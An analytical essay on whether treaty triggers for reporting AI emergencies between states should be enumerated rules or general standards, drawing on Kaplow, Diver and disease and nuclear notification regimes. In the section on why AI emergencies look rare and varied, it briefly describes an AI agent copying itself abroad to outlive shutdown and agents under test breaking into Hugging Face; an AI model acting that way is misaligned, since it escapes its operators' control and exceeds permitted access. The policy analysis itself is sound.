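# Rules or Standards for Reporting Rare AI Emergencies Between States

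## Notification duties and two ways to write their triggers

An international notification duty obliges a state to warn other states, or an international organisation, when something dangerous happens on its territory or under its control. Such duties already exist for nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks, accidents on shared rivers and some military activities. States that agreed to warn each other of AI emergencies would need a notification trigger, the part of the duty that determines which events require a warning. Drafters can list the reportable events in advance, or they can write a general test, such as whether an event is "serious", and leave someone to apply it when something happens.

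Lawyers have long argued over whether to define duties with specific lists or general tests, mostly in domestic law. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of the two approaches. His comparison favours lists where similar events keep recurring and general tests where events are rare and varied. AI emergencies look rare and varied, so general tests seem to suit them better. But governments that negotiate with rivals have reasons to want lists, because a listed duty is easier to check and harder to evade through interpretation. It is unclear how far an argument about domestic law applies to states that do not trust each other.

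### What a notification duty contains

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), adopted by the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), is a useful example because it is short. It has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page of the same name. The duty falls on the state that has the accident, even if a private company runs the plant. That state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA, and any country that is or may be physically affected, the nature of the accident, its time and its exact location. It must then "promptly" provide the cause, the quantity released, the weather forecast and the likely path of the radioactive material. Knowing the wind direction lets a neighbouring country tell people to stay indoors before the material arrives.

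Other treaties differ on whom a state must warn and how soon. Under the World Health Organization's (WHO) *International Health Regulations (2005)*, the main treaty on disease outbreaks, a state warns WHO rather than its neighbours. The aim is to stop disease spreading between countries without needless interference with travel and trade. The article on notification, which the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces with the latest amendments, allows 24 hours from when the state has assessed the event. A separate annex gives national authorities 48 hours to assess an urgent report, so up to three days can pass between the report reaching the capital and the warning reaching WHO without anyone missing a deadline. For shared rivers, *Article 28* of the UN Watercourses Convention sets no fixed time limit. A state must notify "without delay", which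 lawyers have taken to mean as soon as it learns of the emergency. It must also notify countries that are not on the river if the harm could reach them, as when a chemical spill washes out to sea.

It is usually easy to tell which state must notify the others, but it may not be for AI. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, included an article on notifying emergencies in its draft on dangerous activities in general, which appears in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). The draft calls the country where the activity takes place the "State of origin". A reactor is in one country, but an AI model may belong to a company in one country, run in a data centre in a second and work for a customer in a third. Each of those governments could plausibly say that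 the duty belongs to one of the others.

A company will usually be the first to learn of an AI emergency, so a duty between states needs a domestic duty that makes the company tell its government. Reporting then depends on at least two screening decisions, in which a company or a state decides whether a particular event has to be reported. The trigger has to be worded so that both an engineer on the night shift and a foreign ministry can apply it.

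### Rules, standards and mixtures

Kaplow illustrates the two kinds of wording with a traffic law. One version forbids "driving in excess of 55 miles per hour" and the other forbids "driving at an excessive speed". The first is a rule, meaning a legal command whose content is settled before anyone acts. A driver can tell from the speedometer whether they are complying. The second is a standard, a legal command whose content is settled only when someone applies it to an event. A court would decide afterwards whether 50 miles per hour in fog was excessive.

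A notification trigger can take either form. Suppose that states want warning when an AI system gets away from the people running it. They could write:

> A state shall notify the other parties when an AI system has run for more than one hour on computers that its operator had no permission to use.

Or they could write:

> A state shall notify the other parties when an AI system has escaped its operator's control in a way that may seriously harm another state.

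The one-hour version is an enumerated trigger, which is a trigger written as a rule that lists event types or numerical thresholds. The "seriously harm" version is a general test, which is a trigger written as a standard. An engineer with the server logs can apply the one-hour version, though there may be some argument about what counts as permission. To apply the general test, somebody has to predict what the system will do next and how well foreign networks will withstand it, and then decide how much harm counts as serious. But the one-hour version gives poor results in edge cases. It covers a system that spends a weekend mining cryptocurrency on an idle university server but not one that spends fifty-nine minutes inside a hospital network.

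Rules and standards differ only in degree, as Kaplow (1997) points out in *General Characteristics of Rules*. A law against releasing "hazardous substances" into the water becomes more like a rule if it comes with a partial list of substances, or with criteria for judging them. It can also become more like a rule without any change in wording. If everyone knows that the courts will follow a certain government study of which substances are dangerous, the study serves the same purpose as a list. For Kaplow, a law is more like a rule the more of its content people know in advance. So the phrase "may seriously harm another state" would be vague at signature but much less vague ten years later, if the parties had by then published worked examples and stuck to them. The health regulations include several pages of similar examples to help officials decide whether an outbreak is serious or unusual,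 though the examples are not binding.

Many triggers are mixed, combining an enumerated trigger for some events with a general test for the rest. Under the health regulations, for example, a state must always report four named diseases, including smallpox, and must use a set of general questions to assess other worrying events.

The nuclear convention also combines a list with a general test, but an accident must meet both before states have a duty to notify. The accident must involve one of six listed kinds of facility and activity, from reactors to radioactive power sources in space. It must also have caused, or be one that may cause, a release across a border "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State", a phrase the convention does not define. Under the health regulations, an event can qualify by meeting either condition, so listed events must be reported whatever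 anyone thinks of them. Being on the nuclear list does not guarantee that an accident will be reported, because the list only determines which accidents the general test applies to. For other accidents, states "may" notify. A proposal for "a list plus a general clause" for AI emergencies therefore leaves open whether an event must meet both conditions or only one.

### Timing is one question, detail is another

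Rules and standards differ in when a command gets its content, before the event for a rule and after it for a standard. This is a separate question from how detailed the content is, so rules are not necessarily cruder than standards.

An example about airline pilots helps to pull them apart. Colin Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, an article of 1983, imagined an official who must decide when pilots have to stop flying. The official has a sensible aim in mind. Pilots should retire when the accidents they might cause, weighted by likelihood, cost society more than finding and training replacements. Diver offered three ways to put this into law:

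1. No one may fly a commercial aircraft after turning 60.
2. No one may fly a commercial aircraft if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident.
3. No one may fly a commercial aircraft if they fall into a disqualifying category in a set of tables, which combine age, experience, hours flown, weight, blood pressure, eyesight and so on.

The age limit was a real rule that the US aviation regulator adopted in 1959. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, called it "a model of precise policy articulation".

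Diver judged the three versions by three qualities. A command is *transparent* if its words mean the same thing to everyone, *accessible* if people can apply it without much effort, and *congruent* if it produces the results its author wanted. The age limit is transparent and easy to apply, but it grounds many healthy pilots and may leave some dangerous ones in the air. "Unreasonable risk" seems closest to the aim, but people will interpret it very differently. The tables are objective and may sort pilots well, but they are tedious to use. Diver thought one could measure these qualities by giving a sample of people hypothetical cases and recording how often they agreed with each other, how often they agreed with the rulemaker, and how long they took. Running this experiment on a draft AI trigger would be inexpensive.

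The age limit and the tables are both rules, since a pilot can know where they stand before taking off. They differ enormously in detail. Standards vary in detail too, depending on how much trouble the person applying them takes:

| | Little detail | Much detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Content settled beforehand** | No one over 60 | Tables of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight |
| **Content settled on application** | "Unreasonable risk", judged from a glance at the pilot's record | "Unreasonable risk", judged after days of medical tests |

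People who call standards subtle are thinking of the bottom right corner. Kaplow objects that this assumes a judge with nearly unlimited time and money. In an ordinary negligence case over a modest sum, nobody commissions many expert studies. Tax codes and safety regulations, which are mostly rules, draw far more distinctions than a jury would if asked what tax or precautions seemed right.

This matters more for emergencies than for pilots. An official who has to apply "may seriously harm another state" at three in the morning, with half the facts, will go by two or three things that stand out rather than weigh every relevant factor. In practice the general test lands in the bottom left corner, and a list that experts wrote in calm conditions could easily draw finer distinctions than the official does. But a list can also be too long to use in an emergency, since nobody will work through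 Diver's tables during an attack that takes forty minutes.

Neither rules nor standards are easy to fix. Diver considered letting fit pilots over 60 keep flying and found that the exception brought back all the same problems. "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while an exception for anyone who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. Adding a list of factors to "unreasonable risk", such as age, alertness and skill, helps very little unless the law also specifies how much each one counts. A test for AI emergencies that told governments to consider "scale, severity and reversibility" would have the same weakness.

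### Why AI emergencies look rare and varied

Three kinds of event come up again and again when people discuss what an AI warning system should cover.

One kind of emergency is loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operator's wishes and the operator cannot readily stop it. For example, an AI agent under test might copy itself to rented servers abroad and keep working after the company has shut down the original. A related incident occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Another kind is theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. An employee might copy the files to a drive and board a plane. A third kind is help with a biological weapon. A chatbot might guide a customer through growing and spreading a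 pathogen, and the company might find the conversation in its logs three weeks later.

These cases have little in common for a government receiving the warning. In the first, minutes may count, and the useful response is to block network addresses. In the second, the harm may be months away, and the government due to receive the warning could be the one that paid the employee. In the third, the urgent task is for police to find the customer, and the health regulations may require a warning anyway if people fall ill. This is heterogeneity, meaning that events under one duty differ in ways that bear on whether a state should report them. Heterogeneity also lowers frequency in Kaplow's sense, which is how often events occur that are similar enough to be treated the same way. If three emergencies occur in a decade, one of each kind, then each kind has a frequency of one in that decade.

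There are two reasons to be careful with this picture. First, emergencies may be rare while screening decisions are common, since a company might have to examine hundreds of odd events, including near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not), for every one it reports. Second, events that seem different may be the same for reporting purposes. A single entry on a list ("weights of a covered model have left the developer's computers without permission") covers both an AI agent copying its own weights to a foreign server and a spy copying them there, so how varied the events are depends partly on how well the drafter picks the categories.

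### Omission and withholding

A trigger can let an emergency go unreported in two ways. The first is omission, which happens when an enumerated trigger does not cover the emergency. For example, a list might cover theft of weights only from models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. If a developer then gets the same abilities with half that much computation, nobody has a duty to report the theft of that model's weights.

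Withholding occurs when a party does not report an emergency because it reads a general test in its own favour. The Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO) saw how this could happen when it commented on the phrase "appreciable harm" in a draft treaty on shared rivers. AALCO observed that harm one country finds appreciable may be a mere inconvenience to another, and that nobody can assess it objectively without clear standards or a way to settle disputes. It added that a better standard would be difficult to find. The country applying such a test is also seldom neutral, because a government that reports an AI emergency may invite blame, trade restrictions or a rival's close interest in what its laboratories can do.

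A state that hides an event on the list has broken the treaty and has no defence if the facts come out. Under a general test, a state that withholds notice can say that it assessed the event and judged the harm not to be serious. This may be true, and other states cannot easily tell an honest mistake from a self-serving one.

A mixed trigger joined by "or" reduces omissions, but still lets governments withhold emergencies that the list doesn't cover. The nuclear convention's "and" trigger allows both failures. In each of the disease, nuclear, military and AI cases below, the reader can look for emergencies that a list left out and emergencies that a government withheld by reading a test narrowly. Omissions are easier to find, because once an event is public anyone can compare it with the text. Showing that a government withheld an emergency requires knowing what it knew at the time.

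## Kaplow's hazardous chemicals and the cost of rare events

Kaplow uses dry-cleaning solvents, along with the fluids that people drain out of cars, to show when a rule is worth the effort of writing. Thousands of small dry-cleaning shops regularly throw away the same few solvents in much the same way. If the law told them only to dispose of solvents "safely", each shop would have to find out what the solvents do to groundwater or pay someone who knows, and judges would have to go over the same chemistry in every case. It would be much cheaper for the government to study the solvents once and publish the permitted disposal methods.

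Other chemicals turn up in only a few places, and under different conditions each time. One might be used at a mountain research station and another aboard a ship. To write rules for all of them, the government would have to study every combination of chemical and setting, and most of those combinations will never occur. A general ban on dangerous disposal takes little effort to write, and somebody can then research only the one or two cases that come up.

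Kaplow prefers rules for frequent activities because a government pays to draft a rule once, but the savings recur every time someone uses it. He credits several of the points about costs and behaviour to Diver and to Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). According to Johnston's *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process* (1991), Ehrlich and Posner found a long-term trend towards more precise law, which growing social and technological complexity made both necessary and possible. Johnston disagrees, and expects the law to keep swinging between rules and case-by-case judgement.

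An AI emergency seems more like the obscure chemical than the dry-cleaning fluid, but whether it is depends on what one counts. A little algebra helps clarify this.

### The cost model

The appendix to Kaplow's 1992 article turns the example into a model with five quantities:

- *k* is the extra cost of drafting a rule instead of a standard.
- *c* is the extra cost, for each person who seeks advice, of finding out what a standard requires.
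- *e* is the extra cost, for each case, of enforcing a standard.
- *n* is the number of people whose conduct the law governs.
- *p* is the chance that any one of them causes harm and ends up in front of a judge.

The three costs are all differences between a rule and a standard, so anything that costs the same under both drops out.

Suppose that nobody looks up the law before acting, whichever form it takes. Then the form of the law cannot change what people do, and they cause *np* accidents either way. Each accident costs an extra *e* to deal with under a standard, so the standard is cheaper overall if

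> *k* > *npe*

According to the law professor Eric Posner's *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997), a legislature compares the one-time cost of writing a rule with the cost of enforcement multiplied by the expected number of accidents. If accidents are few and the courts are reasonably good at evaluating them, the legislature should not do the research for a rule.

Now suppose that everybody takes advice before acting. Under a standard each of them pays an extra *c*, including the great majority who never harm anyone. The standard is cheaper if

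> *k* > *nc* + *npe*

The value of *p* should be lower here than when nobody took advice, because informed people take more suitable precautions. But the rule and the standard still lead to the same behaviour, so only the legal costs differ.

People may also take advice about a rule and not about a standard, which is probably the most realistic case for a small business. A dry cleaner might read a one-page list of permitted methods but would not pay a lawyer to study old judgments and guess what a court will say. The two forms of law then produce different behaviour. With the rule there are fewer accidents and fewer pointless precautions, though people spend some time reading it. If *b* stands for the average net gain per person from all this, the standard is cheaper only if

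> *k* > *nb* + *npe*

where *p* is the chance of harm among people who have not looked up the law. The gain *b* can be much larger than a lawyer's bill, because it includes all the wells that nobody poisons.

Real populations are mixed, and as Eric Posner notes, the answer then depends on how many people fall into each group. A large AI developer has lawyers and would consult them about either kind of trigger. A university group running an open-weight model might read a short list. Most businesses that use a chatbot would read nothing, but this may not matter much. Kaplow gives the example of complicated rules on which roads trucks may use when carrying hazardous substances. Most drivers never learn these rules, but those who haul hazardous loads every week do, and it is their behaviour that counts. By the same logic, a long list of reportable AI events would not be much of a burden if only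 a few dozen companies ever needed to study it.

Precedent complicates the comparison. A court's decision under a standard can settle the point for later cases, so Kaplow treats a precedent as partly converting the standard into a rule. The legal system then postpones the cost of drafting until the first case arrives, and avoids it entirely if no case does. This makes a standard seem like a sensible way to wait and see which questions come up.

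But waiting for the first case leaves everyone who acts before it without guidance, and Kaplow points out that an important question can stay open for decades after lawyers have identified it. The court also learns from only one accident, when a proper study would have taught it more. And drafters who worry about getting a rule wrong can revise it later, as legislatures constantly do with tax codes. If three AI emergencies occurred in a decade, each of a different kind, they would set three precedents that nobody might ever use again.

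### Counting screening decisions

To apply the model to a notification trigger, *n* has to count screening decisions, because those are the occasions when somebody needs to know what the trigger means. The number of emergencies is *np*, so emergencies can be very rare even when *n* is large, if *p* is small enough. Kaplow makes the same point about courts. An activity may be very common even if there are few reported cases about it, because harm is unlikely, nobody detects it, or the parties settle. The rarity of lawsuits against dry cleaners, for example, is not a reason to do without a rule on solvents.

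The following numbers are invented. Suppose a group of states expects three AI emergencies in ten years. An enumerated trigger costs $20 million more to draft than a general test, mostly for technical studies and extra rounds of negotiation. The general test costs $20,000 more for each screening decision, or a few days' work for an engineer and a lawyer, and $1 million more after each emergency to establish whether the state should have given a warning.

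Looking only at the emergencies, the general test wins easily. It adds $3 million in enforcement costs and saves $20 million in drafting. With the screening decisions included, the general test is cheaper only if

> $20 million > (*n* × $20,000) + $3 million

which means that *n* has to be below 850. That is 85 screening decisions a year. If ten developers share them equally, each can afford to look into one worrying event about every six weeks before the list becomes the cheaper option. At the break-even point about one screening decision in 280 concerns a real emergency, so the emergencies are still rare by any ordinary meaning of the word.

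This result depends on the assumed costs. Companies may dismiss most alerts within minutes, and if a screening decision costs an average of $2,000 extra, the break-even point rises to 8,500 decisions. The parties will also probably have to pay for drafting more than once, because the technology changes every few months. If they revise the list every two years at $5 million a time, four revisions bring the total to $40 million, and at the original screening cost the general test stays cheaper up to 1,850 decisions. Kaplow accepts that the prospect of change makes rules less valuable, but adds that it also makes standards harder to predict. A company that knew how its government read "serious harm" in 2024 could not be confident that the same reading would apply to the models of 2026.

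The example shows that the rarity of emergencies cannot settle the question, because rarity keeps *npe* small but has no effect on *nc*. Anyone who argues for a general test on grounds of cost therefore has to say how often companies will need to apply it and how long that will take.

Governments may be slow to notice this because diplomats and their technical advisers do the drafting, while companies pay for most of the screening. Kaplow cites Diver on the general problem that regulators may care more about their own costs than about private ones. At 1,500 screening decisions in the invented example, the negotiators might still be pleased with a general test that saved them $20 million and cost everyone else $33 million.

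### Choosing type by type

Drafters can decide separately whether to list each type of event, rather than listing all or none as assumed so far. Suppose studying one type and agreeing on its entry costs $0.5 million, so that the $20 million pays for forty entries.

One type, perhaps an AI agent using login details nobody gave it, might lead to 60 screening decisions over the ten years and have a 10% chance of producing an emergency. Listing it would cost $0.5 million and save $1.2 million on screening (60 × $20,000) plus an expected $0.1 million on enforcement, so it belongs on the list. If a type leads to only five screening decisions and has a 5% chance of producing an emergency, listing it would save $0.1 million on screening and an expected $0.05 million on enforcement. That total of $0.15 million is well below the cost of an entry, so the drafters should leave the type to a general test.

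If ten of the forty types are like the common one and thirty are like the uncommon one, there will be 750 screening decisions and an expected 2.5 emergencies. The costs come out as follows:

| Trigger | Drafting | Extra screening and enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test for everything | $0 | $17.5m | $17.5m |
| List of all forty types | $20m | $0 | $20m |
| List of the ten common types, general test for the rest | $5m | $4.5m | $9.5m |

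The general test costs less than the full list, but the mixed trigger costs about half as much as either. The hazardous chemicals example is therefore better read as a case for combining rules and standards than as a case for "standards for rare events". A sensible regulator would specify how to dispose of dry-cleaning fluid and keep a general ban for the substances it has not studied, without needing to classify the whole statute as a rule or a standard.

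The same example shows how heterogeneity lowers the frequency that matters, which is the number of decisions each study can settle. If the 750 screening decisions and 2.5 expected emergencies fall evenly across all forty types, each type comes up about 19 times. Listing a type then saves about $0.44 million, slightly less than the $0.5 million its entry costs, so no type is worth listing even though companies make as many decisions as before. If all 750 decisions concerned a single type, one $0.5 million study would serve them all and save $17.5 million.

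This depends partly on how well someone sorts the events into categories. Merging three kinds of model-weight theft into one entry triples the number of decisions it covers, but this only works if the same reporting decision is right for all three.

Precedent would rarely help with the common type in the table. It has only about a one-in-ten chance of producing an emergency in ten years, so companies would most likely make all 60 screening decisions without a ruling to guide them. The parties could avoid this by issuing rulings before anything goes wrong. Kaplow mentions a procedure of this kind, in which someone asks for a legal decision before starting an activity. An AI company could ask an authority whether a certain kind of event is reportable, and the authority could publish its answer with the names removed. The first company would pay the full $20,000 and the next 59 would pay much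 less. However, each government would have to let foreigners see what had been worrying its companies, and some would probably refuse.

### What could change the answer

The example may overstate the cost of lists. Kaplow suggests that a rule may be worth having for circumstances that arise "even a dozen times". In the invented example, a dozen screening decisions at $20,000 each come to $0.24 million, which is not enough to cover the cost of an entry. At $40,000 each they come to $0.48 million, which does cover it when combined with the small saving on enforcement. A figure of $40,000 seems quite possible if the screening requires outside experts.

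One inquiry may also inform the rules for many types of event. Listing the thirty uncommon types separately would cost $15 million and save only $4.5 million, but the rules for most of them might depend on the same facts. For example, a single study of how much damage a stolen model could do without its developer's safeguards would help with every type in which weights go missing. If drafters could deal with all thirty for less than $4.5 million, they should list those too. Likewise, a toxicologist who has worked out how a compound breaks down in water does not have to start again for each new setting.

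Unforeseeable events favour the general test, however much is spent on drafting. A drafter can estimate how often a known type of event will occur, but cannot write an entry for one that nobody has thought of. AI emergencies are likely to be especially hard to foresee, because new abilities create new ways for things to go wrong. Broad entries help a little. An entry on missing weights, for example, covers methods of theft that do not exist yet, but it does not cover an emergency that involves no weights, intrusion or pathogen, which a general clause might.

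Eric Posner's more basic objection is that nobody could use the model. To choose between a rule and a standard, a legislature has to estimate the cost of drafting, the cost of enforcement, the price of legal advice, the likely harm, and the chance of an accident with and without advice. If it holds hearings and commissions studies to estimate these, it will also learn enough to write the rule, so it should write the rule. On that view, legislatures would never issue standards. If it guesses instead, it needs a method for deciding whether the guess is good enough, then a method for choosing that method, and so on forever. Posner adds that real legislatures do very little of this and mostly copy what came before.

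This objection partly holds against the type-by-type calculation, which requires drafters to know that a type will come up 60 times before they have studied it. But counting screening decisions is easier than working out which events deserve a warning. Ten companies could keep a log for a year and sort the entries into rough groups. The count can be approximate, because a type with a 10% chance of an emergency is worth listing if it comes up more than 20 times, whether the true figure is 60 or 45. The drafting cost is harder to estimate, since it depends on how long governments will negotiate.

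### Judging an event while it is happening

In the dry-cleaning example, the shop owner can consult a lawyer days before disposing of the solvent. In an AI emergency, the person interpreting the trigger may have to do so while the damage grows, and may be one of the few people who could stop it. In a footnote that draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, Kaplow discusses the general point that people can make rules in "tranquillity", with good information and time to think, and then rely on them when they have neither.

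An engineer's time is worth far more than usual during an attack, so the $20,000 figure is much too low for the few screening decisions that matter most. Suppose that agreeing that an event "may seriously harm another state" takes five hours longer than seeing that it matches an entry on a list, and that each hour of delay does $10 million of damage abroad. Over three emergencies, the delay would do $150 million of damage, more than seven times the cost of drafting the list.

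People may also reason poorly in these conditions. Korobkin's *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000) compares rules and standards without the usual economic assumption that people always respond to law as rational choice theory predicts. That assumption looks particularly weak for a tired team that may soon be blamed for something.

A list can be slower, though, than a general test that lets an official act on suspicion. This happens when an entry depends on a fact that nobody can establish for two days, such as whether an intruder copied a file or only opened it. Lists are faster when their entries depend on things engineers can see at once. A drafter who takes the time-pressure argument seriously should therefore prefer crude entries to accurate ones, at least for fast-moving events.

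High stakes alone do not justify paying for the list. Kaplow explains in another footnote that higher stakes justify more effort at every stage, including advice and adjudication as well as drafting. In the worked example, if all three costs rise tenfold, to $200 million for drafting, $200,000 for a screening decision and $10 million for enforcement, the break-even point is still 850.

### The cost of a missed emergency

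High stakes matter in a different way, because some emergencies will go unreported, either because a list omits them or because a state withholds them under a general test. Kaplow's 1992 model has no term for the losses from unreported emergencies, and it needs one before it can be of much use in analyzing warnings between states.

Suppose that each of the three emergencies costs other countries $10 billion more if nobody warns them, for a total of $30 billion. If an enumerated trigger misses 25% of emergencies and a general test misses 15%, the general test would miss 0.3 fewer emergencies on average, saving $3 billion. If the percentages are reversed, the enumerated trigger would save $3 billion. Either way, the difference is 150 times the cost of drafting the list.

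More generally, if *L* is the total preventable loss, and *o* and *w* are the shares of emergencies that go unreported through omission and withholding, the general test is better when

> *k* + *oL* > *nc* + *npe* + *wL*

With stakes anywhere near this size, *oL* and *wL* are far larger than the other terms. At 600 screening decisions, for example, the general test is $5 million cheaper in legal costs, but it would lose that advantage if the share of emergencies it missed were just 0.02 percentage points higher than the list's. The cost argument about rare events is therefore nearly irrelevant unless the two kinds of trigger miss almost exactly the same share, even though it seemed to be the main reason for choosing a general test.

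The calculation for each type also changes. The uncommon type, with five screening decisions and a 5% chance of an emergency, was not worth an entry that cost $0.5 million. But a 5% chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $500 million. If governments would withhold one in five such emergencies under a general test but report them under a clear entry, the entry saves an expected $100 million. It would cover its cost even if they withheld only one in a thousand. Drafting cost is therefore no longer a good reason to leave a foreseeable type off the list.

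There are better reasons to leave a type of emergency off the list. Perhaps nobody has thought of it, or nobody can describe it without also describing hundreds of harmless events. Each new entry can also weaken the general clause beside the list, because lawyers sometimes infer that anything missing from a long list was left out on purpose. Drafters can reduce this problem by stating that the list is not exhaustive, but a government looking for an excuse not to report may try the argument anyway.

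The shares *o* and *w* can change as people respond to the text. Johnston illustrates this with two American cases about railway crossings. In 1927 Justice Holmes held that a driver who could not otherwise be sure the line was clear had to stop, look and, if necessary, get out of the car. Seven years later Justice Cardozo pointed out that getting out could be "futile, and sometimes even dangerous", because a fast train might come into view just as the driver turned to walk back to the car.

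Johnston concludes from this that clear rules give drivers too much reason to do exactly what the rule requires, even when that makes an accident more likely, because compliance protects them from liability. They also have no legal reason to do more. In extreme circumstances, drivers may do less or more than the rule requires. Someone who would lose a great deal by stopping may break the rule and accept the liability. Someone who can see that the crossing is unusually dangerous may take another road, because avoiding liability would do little to make up for the harm of a collision.

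States would probably treat a list of AI emergencies in similar ways. A government whose emergency falls just outside the list might report it anyway if the damage is also spreading at home and it needs help, so fewer emergencies would go unreported than the gaps in the list suggest. But a government that expects a report to reveal its most secret military project may not report even an event that is plainly on the list. The $100 million saving above is somewhat high because it was calculated on the assumption that no government would do this.

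Kaplow also notes that being specific in advance can be a mistake in areas such as tax evasion, because clear rules are easier to evade. If the list covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, a developer that dislikes reporting can stay just below that amount. A general test makes this harder, since nobody knows exactly where the line is.

But standards leave room for strategic behaviour that rules avoid when a regulated party knows its own compliance costs and the regulator does not (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014, *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*). In an AI emergency, the reporting state knows what the report would cost it and knows more about the event than anyone else.

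The calculation should also count unnecessary reports. Otherwise the best trigger would be one that required states to report everything, since it would never miss an emergency. Suppose each needless warning costs the recipients $1 million in staff time and disconnected networks. A thousand of them would cost $1 billion, which is significant compared with the $3 billion. Recipients might also stop reading warnings carefully. Vague duties can encourage unnecessary reports when there are penalties for silence. Kaplow mentions the suggestion that malpractice liability makes doctors practise overly defensive medicine, though he says that uncertainty can also lead people to take too little care. A company that faces a large fine at home might report every odd event to its government, which faces no fine abroad and might pass on very few.

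### Two assumptions that fail between states

In the legal system the model describes, someone without a stake in the outcome decides what a standard means, as a judge would in a case about a dry cleaner's use of solvent. Between states there is often no such person, and the government that has the emergency may apply the standard to itself. Lists can limit that government's discretion and make its conduct easier to verify, but *k*, *c* and *e* do not include either advantage.

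The lack of a judge also makes the arithmetic misleading. The term *npe* is the extra cost of enforcing a standard when harm occurs. If nobody ever examines whether a state should have reported, enforcement costs nothing and *npe* is zero, so a standard looks cheaper than it would with a competent court to enforce it. Kaplow was writing about legal systems that have courts, so his conditions *k* > *npe* and *k* > *nc* + *npe* do not apply directly to a treaty.

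The other assumption is that a command has the same content whether someone settles it before or after the event. Kaplow needs this to isolate the effect of timing. If a study beforehand would find a chemical too dangerous to pour down the drain, a court investigating later would find the same, so the only question is when to pay for the research. Courts make mistakes, but there is no particular reason for a judge's mistakes about solvents to always favour the shop.

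A government judging its own emergency is likely to err toward not warning other states. While states are negotiating, none of them knows who will have the next emergency and who will need the warning, so each has some reason to accept a threshold that would suit it in either position. (This is less true if one state has most of the advanced AI companies and expects to do most of the reporting.) Once an emergency has happened, the government concerned knows that it would be the one giving the warning, and it weighs embarrassment that is sure to come against harm to foreigners that may never occur. So even if a list and a general test covered exactly the same events when the agreement was signed, the general test would probably produce fewer warnings.

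## Disease outbreaks: from a short list to a four-question test

For most of the twentieth century, governments used a list to decide which disease outbreaks to report to each other. When the League of Nations started a weekly bulletin of outbreaks in 1926, it covered five notifiable diseases: cholera, plague, smallpox, yellow fever and typhus, according to the centenary issue of WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026). The International Health Regulations of 1969 also used a list, which by the 1990s had shrunk to cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 2005 states replaced it with a combination of a list and a general test, relying mainly on the test. Researchers have since measured how officials apply that test, so disease reporting is a good case for checking the worry that governments will give too few warnings if they judge their own emergencies.

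### What the list left out

The old list was easy to apply. A health ministry knew that it had to report a confirmed case of cholera to WHO but did not have to report an unfamiliar disease. HIV and Ebola both emerged while the 1969 regulations were in force, and neither was added to the list.

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal pneumonia, broke out in southern China in late 2002. Since it was not one of the three listed diseases, China had no duty under the regulations to report it. The first reports came more than two months after the first cases were discovered, when over 300 people in China already had the disease (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016, *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*). Travellers soon carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. The list had left a gap, but a duty to report might not have prevented the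 delay, because Chinese officials went on understating the outbreak for weeks after it became public.

Experts had known about the list's weakness for years. *Prospects for Emerging Infections in East and Southeast Asia*, a review written a decade after SARS, notes that attempts to revise the regulations began before 2003 and that the outbreak made them urgent.

If states had responded by writing a longer list, it would probably still have missed many events of international concern. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) asked three experts which of 175 events, from a catalogue of emerging diseases that ends in 2004, had turned out to be of international concern. The experts picked 46, of which 19 involved a new pathogen. Nobody can list a pathogen by name before discovering it, so even a list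 of every known disease would have omitted about 41% of the 46 events.

That percentage is too high for disease in general, because the catalogue contains only emerging diseases and so omits the ordinary cholera outbreaks that a list would catch. A broad entry such as "human influenza caused by a new subtype" would also catch some new pathogens, but only those that resemble a familiar one.

The 2005 regulations instead define disease as a harmful illness or medical condition "irrespective of origin or source". *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) explains that states now have to notify WHO of every event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern". Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.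 The state only has to decide whether an event *may* be such an emergency, and WHO's Director-General then decides whether it is one. Officials needed a way to judge this, so the drafters gave them a decision procedure, which *Global Public Health Security* (Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues, 2007) describes as a consequence of widening the duty beyond three diseases.

### How the test works

The procedure is in Annex 2 of the regulations. An official starts by checking what kind of event it is:

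| Event | What the official must do |
|---|---|
| Smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS | Notify WHO, even of a single case |
| Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, or a disease of special national or regional concern, such as dengue | Answer four questions |
| Any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause | Answer four questions |

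Ebola and an unknown fever lead to the same four questions, but listing Ebola means that officials must ask them. An official may decide that an unfamiliar event is too minor to be of "potential international concern" and never reach the questions. The listing is therefore a rule about procedure, and a standard still determines the result.

The official then asks:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
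2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

A state must notify WHO if it answers "yes" to at least two of the four questions. With fewer, it does not have to notify yet, but should reassess the event when more information arrives. Eleven of the sixteen possible combinations of answers require notice.

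The bar is lower still in practice, because the annex breaks the four questions into eleven smaller ones, and a single "yes" to a smaller question is enough for a "yes" to the main one. For example, the answer to the question about travel and trade is "yes" if foreign officials or the international media have asked for more information, and that gives an event one of the two "yes" answers needed for notification.

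That question also makes a duty to report more likely when a state expects other countries to close their borders or stop buying its food, even though those are the outbreaks it has most reason to hide.

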